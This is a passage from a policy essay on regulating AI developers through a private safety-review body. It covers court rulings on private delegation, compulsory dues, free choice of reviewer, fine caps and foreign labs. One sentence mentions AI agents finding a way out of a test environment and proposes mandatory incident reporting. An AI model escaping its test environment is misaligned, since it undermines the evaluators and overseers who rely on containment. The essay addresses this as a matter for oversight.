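Recent rulings have depended on how much control the government keeps over the private body. In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to write safety rules for horse racing. An appeals court struck the law down because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the authority's rules, so Congress gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected that the authority could still investigate and sue people without enough supervision. Two other appeals courts upheld the law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington held that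 FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm would be out of business before anyone could correct a mistake.

SAFA would reportedly have no government oversight, so a law compelling developers to join it would probably fail in court. For such a law to have a good chance, Congress would need to let an agency change the body's rules, supervise its investigations and review any expulsion before it took effect. The agency would need its own experts to do this properly, so private review would save the government less than it first appears.

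Compulsory dues raise a separate problem. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make lawyers join and fund a professional body, but not to make them pay for political causes unrelated to regulating the profession. An AI body with compulsory membership would likewise need to keep its reviews separate from any general lobbying.

### Requiring a review but leaving membership free

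Congress could avoid much of this by requiring a review and letting developers choose the reviewer, which could be a body like SAFA, another licensed reviewer or CAISI. An agency would set the minimum standard, so no group of companies would be making law for its rivals. A start-up that distrusted SAFA's founders could be reviewed elsewhere, and Meta could accept a review without submitting to the founders' leadership.

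This rule would work only if the reviews were about equally strict. If SAFA took six weeks and tested for biological and cyber risks, while another reviewer took one week and only read documents, developers in a hurry would choose the faster reviewer. The agency would have to specify which tests every reviewer ran and what access they had. CAISI would also need enough staff to review developers that no private reviewer wanted. SECO, the SEC's programme for brokers outside the industry's association, lasted less than twenty years, partly because overseeing them was a burden on the government.

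A developer that chose another reviewer would still miss what SAFA's members teach one another. In turn, if its agents found a new way out of a test environment, members might not hear about it for months. Congress could address this separately by requiring every reviewed developer to report such incidents to a shared system and receive its warnings.

Governments could fine developers that have no review. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a developer's fines at a share of its revenue, such as 2 per cent. The cap would be $400 million for the invented laboratory and $400,000 for the start-up with $20 million in revenue. That is half the estimated cost of a review visit, so the start-up would save money by paying the fine. Only a power to halt its training or sales would give it a strong reason to comply.

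### Developers abroad

None of these measures gives the American government much power over a developer in China. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no American government contracts to lose. Protection from American lawsuits matters little to a company with few assets in the United States, and a Chinese laboratory can refuse to let an American verifier in. The Fable 5 order, which kept foreigners from using an American model, couldn't have stopped Americans from downloading a foreign one.

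Purchasing rules can at least affect which foreign models agencies use. GSA's March draft would have banned AI components that non-American companies made or controlled, but the agency dropped the ban after criticism, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Under the final clause, contractors must use American systems as far as they can and disclose any changes made to a model for a foreign government. FedScoop notes that they don't have to extend the rules on foreign control to fully open models, which are released with their code and training data as well as their weights. Models released with only their weights, as most Chinese ones are, don't get that exemption.

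Foreign competition also makes strict rules at home harder to pass. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as government approval of models, Eastland and Cook reported. His concern about delay is reasonable, but the June order kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks with no published procedure, and a predictable review might have harmed Anthropic less.

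Frazier suggests that other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the American government. If so, a French or Indian regulator could recognise its reviews, and a developer that wanted to sell in several countries would gain more from a single review. Moonshot might then volunteer in order to win customers in France or India, whatever the American government required.
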